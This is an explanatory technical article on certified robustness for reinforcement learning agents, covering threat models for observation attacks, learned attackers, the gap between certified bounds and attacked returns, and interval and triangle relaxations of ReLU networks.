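# Certified Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Agents: Threat Models and the Tightness of Worst-Case Bounds

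## What a certificate of worst-case return is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by giving it numerical rewards for the results. Most agents today choose their actions with a neural network, and a small, well-chosen change to a network's input can change its output completely. Anyone who can tamper with what an agent observes may therefore be able to make it fail without altering the agent itself. Developers train agents under attack and test them against known attacks, but new attacks have repeatedly defeated these defences. Certified robustness aims to prove that an agent will still earn at least a certain average reward, whatever an attacker of a stated kind does.

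### Cart-pole as a decision process

Cart-pole is a standard small test problem in which an agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses a version in which the agent observes four numbers at each time step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent then pushes the cart left or right. It earns one point for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical, up to 200 points.

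Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In cart-pole, the state is the four numbers and the transition rule is the physics of the cart and pole.

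A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. With discounting, the reward at step *t* is first multiplied by γ to the power *t*. Without discounting, the return in cart-pole is the number of steps the pole stayed up. Starting positions vary and some policies act partly at random, so the usual measure is the expected return, which is the average over this randomness.

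The Q-function gives the expected return for taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. A deep Q-network is a neural network trained to estimate it. The agent computes Q-values for "left" and "right" and takes the action with the higher value.

That works when there are only a few actions to compare. Many robots have continuous actions, such as the torque on each joint, and their networks usually output the action directly. When an agent chooses between two actions, it is possible to prove that an attack does not change its decision at all. But almost any change in the observation changes a continuous action slightly, so the proof has to cover how far the action moves and how much that reduces the return.

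### The worst case for a fixed policy

Suppose an attacker now sits between the sensors and the agent. At each step the attacker replaces the true state *s* with a false observation ν(*s*), chosen from a permitted set such as all observations within a distance ε of the truth. The agent acts on the false observation, while the cart and pole carry on from where they really are. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its usual formal shape. Other attackers alter the agent's actions or part of a camera image. The exact statement of what the attacker may do is the threat model. The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest expected return that any attacker within the threat model can force:

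$$V_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The policy stays fixed here. It does not learn during the attack, and the minimum covers attackers who know it perfectly.

An agent's return under random noise is a poor estimate of its worst-case return. When Everett and colleagues shifted each of the four cart-pole observations by up to 0.075 in a direction chosen to harm an ordinary agent's performance, its average return fell from 200 to 105. Random noise of up to 0.5, more than six times as large, lowered it only to 145. The 105 comes from one approximate attack, so the worst-case return at 0.075 may be lower.

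An agent can have this weakness even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world in which the agent looked up its action in an exact table. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by one square kept it away from its goal and made it hit a trap repeatedly.

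For a problem with a few states, the worst-case return can be calculated exactly. The 2020 paper proves that repeating a simple update converges to it. In each state, the update picks the permitted false observation that gives the lowest reward plus discounted future value. Cart-pole has infinitely many states, and the search for the worst observation runs through a neural network, which makes the exact calculation impractical. The 2021 paper instead trains a second network to act as the attacker by minimizing the agent's reward. A perfect attacker would reveal the worst-case return, but a trained one may fall short of it, so the true worst case could be lower than the return it finds by an unknown amount.

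### Certificates, and what lies between them and the attacks

A certificate is a proved lower bound on the worst-case return. The term also covers proofs about single decisions. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a bound on the cumulative reward from the perturbation size up to which the agent's action in a given state stays the same.

A bound is sound if it is never better than the truth. Soundness alone is cheap. No cart-pole reward is negative, so zero is a sound certificate for every cart-pole policy, and a useless one. What separates a useful certificate from a useless one is its looseness, the distance between the bound and the true worst case. A bound with little looseness is tight. (Some papers use "tight" in another sense. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call their bound tight because some combination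 of environment and policy attains it. For a particular cart-pole agent the same bound can still be loose.)

Completeness is a property of the verifier, the program that produces the proof. Suppose the question is whether an agent will push right for every observation within ε of the present one. A fast verifier computes a region that contains every output the network could produce, plus some that it could not. If "right" has the higher value throughout the region, the answer is yes, and if "left" does, the answer is no. If "right" is higher in some parts of the region and "left" in others, the fast verifier has no answer. A complete verifier continues until it has one, for instance by splitting the set of observations into smaller pieces. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that the problem is NP-hard and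 that the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case.

Most of the evidence about certificates rests on one ordering:

**certificate ≤ worst-case return ≤ return under any attack actually tried**

Suppose a cart-pole agent has a certificate of 120, and the strongest attack anyone has tried reduces its return to 180. The worst-case return then lies between 120 and 180. The gap of 60 combines the looseness of the certificate and the weakness of the attack, but these two numbers don't show how much each contributes. Researchers might narrow the gap by raising the 120 with a better proof or lowering the 180 with a better attack.

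*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The state is a single number that starts at 1. The agent's action equals the state it observes. The next state is the old state plus the action, plus zero-mean noise, and the reward at each step is the state plus the action. An episode lasts two steps, and the attacker may shift each observation by up to 0.5.

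We get a certificate by carrying the lowest and highest possible values through the calculation. The first observation, and so the first action, lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The first reward and the second state therefore each lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation lies between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The total lies between 4 and 8, so the certificate is 4.

| Shifts to the two observations | Expected return |
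|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| +0.1, then −0.4 | 5.9 |
| −0.2, then −0.3 | 5.1 |
| −0.5, then −0.5 | 4 |

The first three rows come from Yang and colleagues. The last row shows that the certificate is exactly tight, so the 1.1 gap left by the first three rows is due entirely to weak attacks.

The same thing happens in experiments. On two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, an attack considered strong in 2020 left the agents with small positive returns, less than a tenth of what they earned undisturbed. The learned attacker of 2021 made them move in the wrong direction and collect large negative returns. Any estimate of how loose a bound was would have been far too high if it relied on the older attack.

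So a wide gap between the certified bound and the return under attack is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues attacked their own defended agents and found them much more robust than the certificate guaranteed, but they say they cannot tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack weak. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks on training data, also reports returns well above the certified bound and describes the bound as conservative. The bound may be conservative, but the gap alone does not prove it. A closed gap is much more informative, because it means that both the certificate and the attack have reached the worst case. Wu and colleagues found no gap for some agents across a wide range of attack strengths.

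The ordering holds only if all three quantities refer to the same policy and the same threat model. It also applies to expected returns, and an average over a limited number of test episodes can differ from the expected return by chance. Kumar and colleagues show that the certified lower bound for their defended agents in cart-pole and Pong is higher than the measured return of undefended agents under attack. This is good evidence that the defence is worth having, but it does not show how loose the bound is, because the two numbers belong to different agents.

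### Where looseness enters

Some looseness comes from the bound on the network. Finding the exact minimum of a network's output over a set of observations takes a lot of computation, so most methods replace the network with a simpler lower bound and minimise that. Everett and colleagues describe a series of such bounds, each requiring less computation than the one before and giving an equal or lower value. In a collision-avoidance task where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the lowest Q-value they found by sampling for one action was 0.3, while the fast bound for the same set of observations was 0.16.

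The rest comes from enlarging the set of attacks or environment behaviors considered until the problem becomes solvable. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger convex set over which a standard solver can find the minimum. The bound stays sound because the minimum over a larger set can't be higher. But the larger set may include attacks that no real attacker could carry out, and these can lower the certified bound. Yang and colleagues do something similar with the environment, learning a model of it and adding a margin for the model's errors at every step.

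A small change to the toy problem above shows how bounding states and actions separately can loosen the worst-case bound. Let the second reward be the second state minus the first action. Ignoring noise, this difference is always 1, the starting state, whatever the attacker does. Separate bounds give 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, because they pair the lowest state with the highest action, a combination no attack can produce. A more precise bound on the network would not help, since the policy in this example is trivial and its bound is already exact.

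### What is easily mistaken for a certificate

Testing an agent against known attacks gives only the right-hand side of the ordering. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, searching for failures this way is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that falsification is good at finding faults, but that failing to find any does not prove that the agent has none.

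Adversarial training, which exposes the agent to attacks while it learns, may produce a better policy, but it does not do so reliably, and it produces no bound. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that simple versions often made training unstable or failed against strong attacks. They cite earlier work on Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21, in which adversarial training raised the score under attack from −21 to −5.

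A certificate of worst-case return is different from a proof that the agent never enters an unsafe state. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) explicitly treats the worst-case sum of rewards as a separate problem. Neither guarantee implies the other. In the collision-avoidance task, when Everett and colleagues set their agent's caution too high, it ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal, so it was safe but earned nothing. The penalty for a collision in that task is only 0.25. An agent that collided in every fifth episode and reached the goal in the rest would have an expected return of 0.75, so a certificate of 0.75 would not rule out those collisions.

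The subtlest confusion is to treat a bound on the network's own estimate of value as a bound on return. Everett and colleagues' method computes a guaranteed lower bound on each Q-value and picks the action with the highest one. They state that "Q-value" here means the network's approximation, and they assume that training has made it accurate. Kumar and colleagues object that the guarantee therefore applies to the network's output and not to the reward the agent will actually get. If the network's estimates are too high, so is the bound. Even with a perfect network there would be a problem, because a Q-value describes a future in which the agent sees correctly from the next step on, while in most threat models the attacker will still be there.

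The worst-case return is an average over the environment's randomness, but not over the attacker's choices. An expected return of 120 in cart-pole could mean 120 steps in every episode, or 200 steps in three episodes out of five and an almost immediate fall in the other two. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which trains agents to achieve higher certified returns, therefore certifies the expected return and tests individual games separately by attacking them. Wu and colleagues also bound the median return and, for deterministic environments, the return itself.

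Methods that add random noise to the observations estimate their bounds from sampled episodes, and an unlucky sample can give a bound that is too high. The confidence level limits how likely this is. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and a confidence level of 95 per cent, and Li and colleagues used a level of 99 per cent. A guarantee that averages over random perturbations is weaker than either of these guarantees, because a real attacker does not choose perturbations at random.

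### The kinds of method

Marzari and colleagues classify methods for verifying trained policies by how far ahead they look and by whether their guarantees are formal, covering every case, or probabilistic. They also record how strong each guarantee is, such as whether a formal method is complete as well as sound.

| | Formal | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Single step** | Proves that no observation in a given region leads to an unsafe action | Bounds the probability of an unsafe action within the region |
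| **Multi-step** | Proves that the agent and its environment together never reach an unsafe state | Bounds the probability that a whole run obeys a stated rule |

Single-step methods are far more mature, and general-purpose network verifiers can check single-step properties because the environment plays no part. Only three entries in the survey's table of tools cover more than one step, and the survey finds no standard benchmarks for such methods. It sorts properties into robustness, safety and the mapping of unsafe regions, with no category for return. Certificates of return count as multi-step, and most count as probabilistic because they depend on sampled episodes or on a learned model of the environment.

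They are also fairly recent. Everett and colleagues presented the first version of their method in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues added certificates for single actions in 2020. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each published bounds on the return of a whole episode. In 2023, Yang and colleagues extended these bounds to robots with continuous actions without relying on added noise, and *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed how to compute the bound for noise-based policies directly, as a convex optimisation problem. Li and colleagues built on that approach in September 2026 to certify a measure of return that also penalises variability. They tested it on a machine-replacement task, a simulated lunar lander and cart-pole.

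## What the attacker is allowed to do

A certificate holds only against the attackers that its threat model allows, so the same policy can have a high certified return under one threat model and a uselessly low one under another. Five choices define a threat model: what the attacker changes, which norm measures the size of a change, whether the budget covers one step or a whole episode, whether the attacker can react to events, and what the attacker knows.

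Most research concerns attackers who change the agent's observation. Other attackers change the action before it reaches the motors, or change one region of a camera image. Corrupting the agent's training data is a different threat because it changes the policy itself. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* measures this threat by the number of altered trajectories or transitions.

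Let δ_t be the false observation minus the true one at step *t*. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any number in the observation. Its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets the attacker shift all four numbers in a cart-pole observation by 0.1 at once, while an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.1 in one of them or 0.05 in all four. The observations within such a limit form a norm ball around the true one.

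A per-step budget ε renews at every step, and the attacker loses whatever part of it goes unused. Kumar and colleagues instead give the attacker a single ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \le B$$

The attacker can spread B over the steps in any way, for instance by saving it for moments when the pole is already leaning.

An adaptive attacker chooses each perturbation after seeing what has happened so far, while a non-adaptive attacker fixes the whole series before the episode starts. The difference matters only if the episode involves randomness. When the environment and the policy are both deterministic, an attacker who knows them and the starting state can compute the entire episode beforehand.

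Certificates usually place no limit on the attacker's knowledge, since even an ignorant attacker could find the worst perturbations by luck. Recent evidence also suggests that ignorance gives little protection. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked simulated controllers with only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour to work from. They trained a stand-in policy and a model of the dynamics, then searched for perturbations that would drive the stand-in towards unsafe states. On a small real robot, the same approach sent the robot off its track in 17 of 19 runs, while random perturbations within the same limit never did so in 5 runs. With direct access to the controller's network, the method succeeded in all 5 runs. In one driving simulator, the attack raised the number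 of speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 11.93 but lowered the return only from 256.5 to 246.7, so a certificate of return would not reveal that kind of harm.

### The state-adversarial decision process

In a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), a term Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, the attacker can change what the agent observes but not the true state. The only addition to an ordinary MDP is a set B(*s*), for each state *s*, of observations that the attacker may show the agent. Their example is a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. An error in the reading does not change the car's location, but it can make the car drive into a wall.

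This threat model differs from two older ones. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, and the worst case is taken over the transition probabilities, which suits uncertainty about a robot's mass or length. In a two-player Markov game, both players see the true state, and the opponent's actions change it.

For a fixed policy, the attacker's problem is itself an ordinary MDP. In state *s*, the attacker's "action" is the choice of a false observation ŝ from B(*s*). The agent then takes action *a* with probability π(*a*|ŝ), and the environment moves to *s′* with probability *p*(*s′*|*s*,*a*). Both steps follow fixed rules, so they combine into a single transition rule:

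$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker's states, actions, transition rule and reward form an MDP, and the optimal policy in this MDP is the attack that reduces the agent's return to its worst case.

A standard result is that, under mild conditions, such an MDP has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. Each state therefore has a worst false observation, whatever happened earlier in the episode. Zhang and colleagues assumed a memoryless attacker. If the agent is also memoryless and the budget applies per step, an attacker with memory could do no better.

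Other threat models need a larger state. If the budget covers the whole episode, the attacker's state must include the remaining budget. It must also include the step number if the episode has a fixed length, as in cart-pole, and the contents of the agent's memory if the agent has one. The argument still works, but the attacker has a bigger problem to solve.

The attacker faces a sequence of decisions, so choosing the most damaging perturbation at each step may not do the most damage overall. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent near a trap. A short-sighted attacker only keeps the agent from taking its best action at each step, while one that plans ahead leads the agent into the trap.

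Finding the best policy against the strongest attacker is harder than finding the best attack on a fixed policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state. In one three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker gets no reward under attack, while acting at random still gets some. Certificates avoid this difficulty because they apply to a fixed policy.

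### Learned attackers

When states are images or long lists of joint angles, nobody can solve the attacker's MDP exactly, so researchers train a neural network to attack. As with any attack that is tried, the return under a learned attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, even if the training method would find the optimal attack in theory. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks in the name of their 2021 learned attack.

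A trained attacker can be much weaker than its budget allows, as results on Pong show. The 2021 attacker has to produce a complete perturbation of the observation, which in an Atari game is a whole image. With a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it left a Pong agent with a score of 20 out of a possible 21. PA-AD, which Sun and Zheng's group published later that year, reduced the score to −21 with the same budget. One part of PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to find which action would harm the agent most in the long run. The other part uses the agent's own network to compute a perturbation that pushes the agent towards that action. Pong has only a few actions, so the first part has much less to learn than a network that must produce images.

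The table gives returns for the simulated walking robot Ant with a per-step ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. Robust SARSA, the strongest attack of 2020, trains its own Q-function and steers the agent towards actions with low Q-values.

| How the agent was trained | No attack | Robust SARSA (2020) | Learned attacker (2021) | PA-AD (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
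| To act alike on similar observations | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Against the learned attacker | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Against PA-AD | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

In 2020, the agent in the second row seemed to lose only a fifth of its return. A year later, the upper bound on its worst-case return was negative for the same agent and budget. But the newest attack was not always the strongest. On HalfCheetah, an agent with ordinary training had a return of −660 under the learned attacker and −356 under the newer PA-AD.

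In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou reported a much larger search in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. They varied the training settings of the same three methods and tested six defences on three simulated robots. The score of an agent trained with WocaR-RL, a defence from 2022, fell from 5,666 to −89 on HalfCheetah and from 6,403 to 185 on Walker2d. Scores fell less with the paper's own defence, Advis, from 4,781 to 4,111 on HalfCheetah and from 4,627 to 2,155 on Walker2d.

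The attacker settings that worked best against one defence were mostly not the best against another, so an attacker tuned on one agent can make a different agent look robust. Robust SARSA, the oldest of the three attack methods, gave the lowest return in 10 of the 18 combinations of robot and defence, and PA-AD in only one. Some of the apparent progress between 2020 and 2021 may therefore have come from better tuning rather than better methods. The search took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, and its results are only upper bounds on the worst-case return.

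### Larger and smaller sets of attacks

A certificate against a set of attacks also covers any subset of them, though it may be looser for the subset. For example, a certificate against adaptive attackers also covers attackers who choose their whole attack in advance.

Attack results carry over in the opposite direction, because the return under an attack from the smaller set is an upper bound on the worst-case return for the larger set too. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) trained HalfCheetah agents against perturbations of one fixed size. The agents coped with that size but did worse against much smaller or larger perturbations. A budget of 0.3 also permits a perturbation of 0.1, so testing an agent only at the full 0.3 can overstate its robustness.

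The inclusion rule also makes it possible to compare budgets in different units. Take a per-step ℓ∞ budget ε, observations made up of *d* numbers, and an episode of *T* steps. At each step the squared ℓ2 norm is a sum of *d* squares, none larger than ε², so it is at most *d*ε². Over the episode these add up to at most *dT*ε², and therefore

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \le \varepsilon\sqrt{dT}$$

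An episode-wide certificate with B = ε√(*dT*) thus covers every attack within the per-step budget ε. A smaller B would not be enough, because an attacker who shifts every number by ε at every step uses the full ε√(*dT*). In cart-pole, *d* is 4 and *T* is 200, so B = 28.3ε. Everett and colleagues attacked their cart-pole agent with per-step shifts of 0.075, so an episode-wide certificate would need B = 2.12 to cover their attacks. A certificate with B = 1 covers per-step shifts only up to 0.035.

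The larger set includes many attacks that the per-step budget forbids. With B = 28.3ε, the attacker could shift all four observations by 2ε for 50 steps and leave the other 150 unchanged, or shift one observation by 28.3ε in a single step. The certificate must hold against every attack in the larger set, so it may be far below the worst-case return for the per-step budget.

Converting in the other direction is no tighter. An episode-wide budget B lets the attacker change one number by B in a single step, so a per-step certificate needs ε = B to cover that attack. Converting there and back therefore multiplies the budget by 28.3 in cart-pole, and would multiply it by about 2,656 for 1,000 steps of 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images.

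### Does a small norm ball stand for realistic attacks?

Norm balls are convenient for proofs. The argument that they also represent realistic attacks has four steps:

1. A realistic perturbation is either an ordinary sensor error or the work of an attacker who wants to avoid detection.
2. Sensor errors have a known limit, and a person or a program monitoring the observations would notice a large change.
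3. A norm measures what "large" means here.
4. Realistic perturbations therefore lie in a ball with some small ε, and a certificate for that ball covers them.

The argument works best for sensor errors. If a GPS receiver has a known maximum error, ε can be set to that error. Even then, the harm an error of that size does depends on where the agent is. Schott and colleagues describe an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. On open ground it can recover from a badly wrong observation, but on the bridge the same error may make crossing impossible. A single ε is therefore too strict for one place or too lenient for the other.

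The argument that large perturbations would be detected assumes that someone is watching. An attacker who controls the camera feed can send any image, and keeps perturbations small only to avoid notice. Defenders of a perturbation limit can reply that some limit is necessary, because an attacker who is allowed to show the agent anything can make its observations worthless, leaving no useful certificate.

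The third step is the weakest when the observations are images. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a street scene under a norm-bounded attack with ε = 15/255. The noise is easy to see, but the pedestrians have not moved. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, an image-generating network, to produce a different but realistic scene that fits what came before. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing. Another shows the agent an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing. SHIFT cut rewards by more than 50 per cent in various environments and broke defences that had withstood norm-bounded attacks. Its images were also harder to detect on several measures. Simpler changes can also work. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025)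 cites a 2023 finding by Korkmaz that agents trained for robustness remained vulnerable to perturbations along directions that do not depend on the policy.

SHIFT needs a powerful attacker, who sees the true state in real time and knows the policy and its defences. Certificates normally assume an attacker with the same knowledge, so those who defend certificates can hardly object to this assumption. Some papers limit their claims instead. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which proposes a defence, states that its threat model covers only perturbations within the ε-ball and that its results do not apply to attacks like SHIFT.

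If the attacker can show an empty crossing whenever a pedestrian is there, a policy that sees only the current image must either brake at every crossing that looks empty or sometimes hit someone. The worst-case return is therefore low for every such policy, and a certificate guaranteeing a higher return would be false. To resist the attack, the agent would need memory or another sensor, and SHIFT's imaginary drives are meant to defeat memory too.

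Small balls are still useful as a minimum requirement, because an agent that fails inside one also fails against every larger set. The Pong result above is an extreme case, since a change of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. An attacker could not make this change in the image file and would have to add it after the software converted the pixels to decimal numbers. The result shows how fragile the network is, but it does not describe a practical attack on a camera. A small-ball certificate for images therefore rules out this fragility but does not show that the agent is safe from a realistic attacker.

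### Perturbations correlated over time

Real sensor errors often persist. A GPS receiver that is two metres off now will probably be about two metres off a moment later. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must keep a safety cost below a limit. It argues that existing methods fail against such "temporal-coupled" perturbations because they treat each step independently within a fixed norm ball.

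A certificate for the whole episode with a per-step budget puts no condition on how the perturbations at different steps are related, so it covers a constant error as well as one that changes direction at every step. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) requires each perturbation to stay within ε and to differ from the previous one by no more than a second limit. The second limit only removes attacks, but the remaining ones still had a notable effect on agents trained to be robust, so the training had left weaknesses within the original ε limit.

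Xu and colleagues let the permitted change in the perturbation between steps grow during the episode, by an amount proportional to the size of the last perturbation. Their worst-case calculation also keeps every perturbation within a radius ε, so the inclusion rule still applies. Without this limit, a perturbation could drift out of any fixed ball, and a per-step certificate would no longer apply.

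Knowing that errors are correlated rules out some attacks and so could justify a higher certificate, but it may not help. In the two-step example with a certificate of 4, the worst attack shifts both observations by −0.5. Because the shift is the same at both steps, the worst-case return would still be 4 even if the attacker could not change the perturbation between steps.

### An opponent in the shared world

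An opponent can also defeat an agent without tampering with its observations. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added neutral agents, neither allies nor enemies of the victims, as extra units in the strategy game StarCraft II and extra cars in a driving simulator. These agents learned to move and act in ways that harmed the victims or delayed their task. On one StarCraft map the victims' win rate fell from 96 per cent to zero, and in a highway task it fell from 100 to 12 per cent.

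Peng and colleagues also tested agents trained with CAMP, a certified defence based on adding random noise to observations.

| Win rate | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | CAMP, no attack | CAMP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one marine per side | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Driving through an intersection | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

CAMP made almost no difference in StarCraft. At the intersection, the defended agent did better under attack, but it also did better without an attack, so part of the gain probably came from better driving in general. The attack still reduced its successes by nearly half.

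None of this contradicts CAMP's certificate. The victims' observations were accurate, so the perturbation was zero at every step. But the transition rule had changed, because the next state now depended on the opponent's action as well as the agent's. Raising ε would not help, because even a certificate against every possible false observation holds only under the original transition rule. If another car blocks the road, for example, the agent may be unable to reach its goal whatever it observes. A certificate against such an opponent would have to take the minimum over the opponent's actions, as in a Markov game.

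Training against the opponent gave limited protection. On one StarCraft map, retraining the victims raised their win rate from 0 to 80 per cent under attack, but lowered it from 95 to 35 per cent when there was no attack. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player games, kept the win rate at 82 per cent in the one-marine game, but the rate fell to 38 per cent after the attackers retrained.

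## Convex relaxation of a neural network and the tightness of its bounds

To prove that false observations cannot change an agent's decision, a verifier has to bound the network's output over every observation the attacker may show. Most verifiers are designed for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU neuron computes *z*, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The weighted sum is easy to bound because it is linear, so the difficulty comes from the kink in relu at *z* = 0.

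A network with two neurons is enough to show how the methods differ:

$$g(x) = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The function *g*(*x*) is 0 up to *x* = 0, rises to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5 and stays there, so its exact range is [0, 0.5]. Suppose an attacker can set the observation *x* anywhere between −1 and 1, and a rival action's advantage (its Q-value minus that of the agent's preferred action) is *g*(*x*) − 0.6. The advantage is at most −0.1, so no attack can change the decision, but several standard methods fail to prove this.

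### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

Suppose a neuron's input *z* can range from *l* to *u*. If *u* ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0, and if *l* ≥ 0, it always outputs *z*. In both cases the neuron is called stable, because it is linear over the whole range. If *l* < 0 < *u*, the neuron is unstable and can be on or off. Fixing every neuron as on or off makes the network a linear function, which is easy to maximise, but *n* unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. In *g*, three of the four combinations occur, because relu(*x* − 0.5) can't be on while relu(*x*) is off.

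Nobody knows how to avoid this explosion in general, and there is good reason to think nobody can, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT. This famously hard problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Let 1 mean true and 0 mean false. The neuron relu(*c* − *a* − *b*) then outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. If every clause has such a neuron, 1 minus the sum of their outputs equals 1 only if every clause is true. The network also has to exclude values between 0 and 1. For a variable *a*, the expression *a* − relu(2*a* − 1) is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so a second output that adds up these expressions is 0 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1.

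A program that could always decide quickly whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is 0 would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Verification is therefore NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all NP-hard problems in a practical time. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-hard even if the property to be checked is a linear function of the network's outputs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test problems that uses the encoding to make 100 networks from random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. The right answers are known beforehand, so wrong ones expose bugs in the verifiers.

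NP-hardness describes the worst case, and ordinary networks can be much easier to verify. Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, could take several hours on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. The 2026 competition used 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size and allowed 116 seconds for each property.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lowest and a highest value for each neuron through the network. For a weighted sum, the lowest value combines each positive weight with the lowest value of its input and each negative weight with the highest:

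$$\underline{z} = W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b$$

Here *W*⁺ holds the positive weights, *W*⁻ the negative ones and *b* the constant terms. Swapping *l* and *u* gives the highest value. The method then applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval and moves to the next layer. Bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

In the example, relu(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. The input *x* − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so relu(*x* − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the intervals gives *g* a range of [−0.5, 1]. The rival's advantage could then be as high as 0.4, so the proof fails. For *g* to equal 1, *x* would have to be 1 in one neuron and at most 0.5 in the other. Intervals ignore the fact that both neurons receive the same *x*, much as separate bounds on states and actions earlier allowed a combination that no attack can produce.

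### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps each neuron's output tied to its input. The graph of *y* = relu(*z*) from *l* to *u* is a bent line. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and the smallest convex set around this bent line is a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

No convex relaxation of a single ReLU, as a function of *z* alone, can be tighter.

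The triangle is closely related to an exact description of the neuron. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, use a standard encoding with a switch *s* that must be either 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le z - l(1-s), \quad y \le us$$

Setting *s* = 1 forces *y* = *z*, and setting *s* = 0 forces *y* = 0. If *s* can take any value between 0 and 1, the largest *y* that the last two inequalities allow occurs at *s* = (*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), which gives the upper side of the triangle. The relaxation therefore drops only the requirement that *s* be 0 or 1, and that requirement makes the problem hard.

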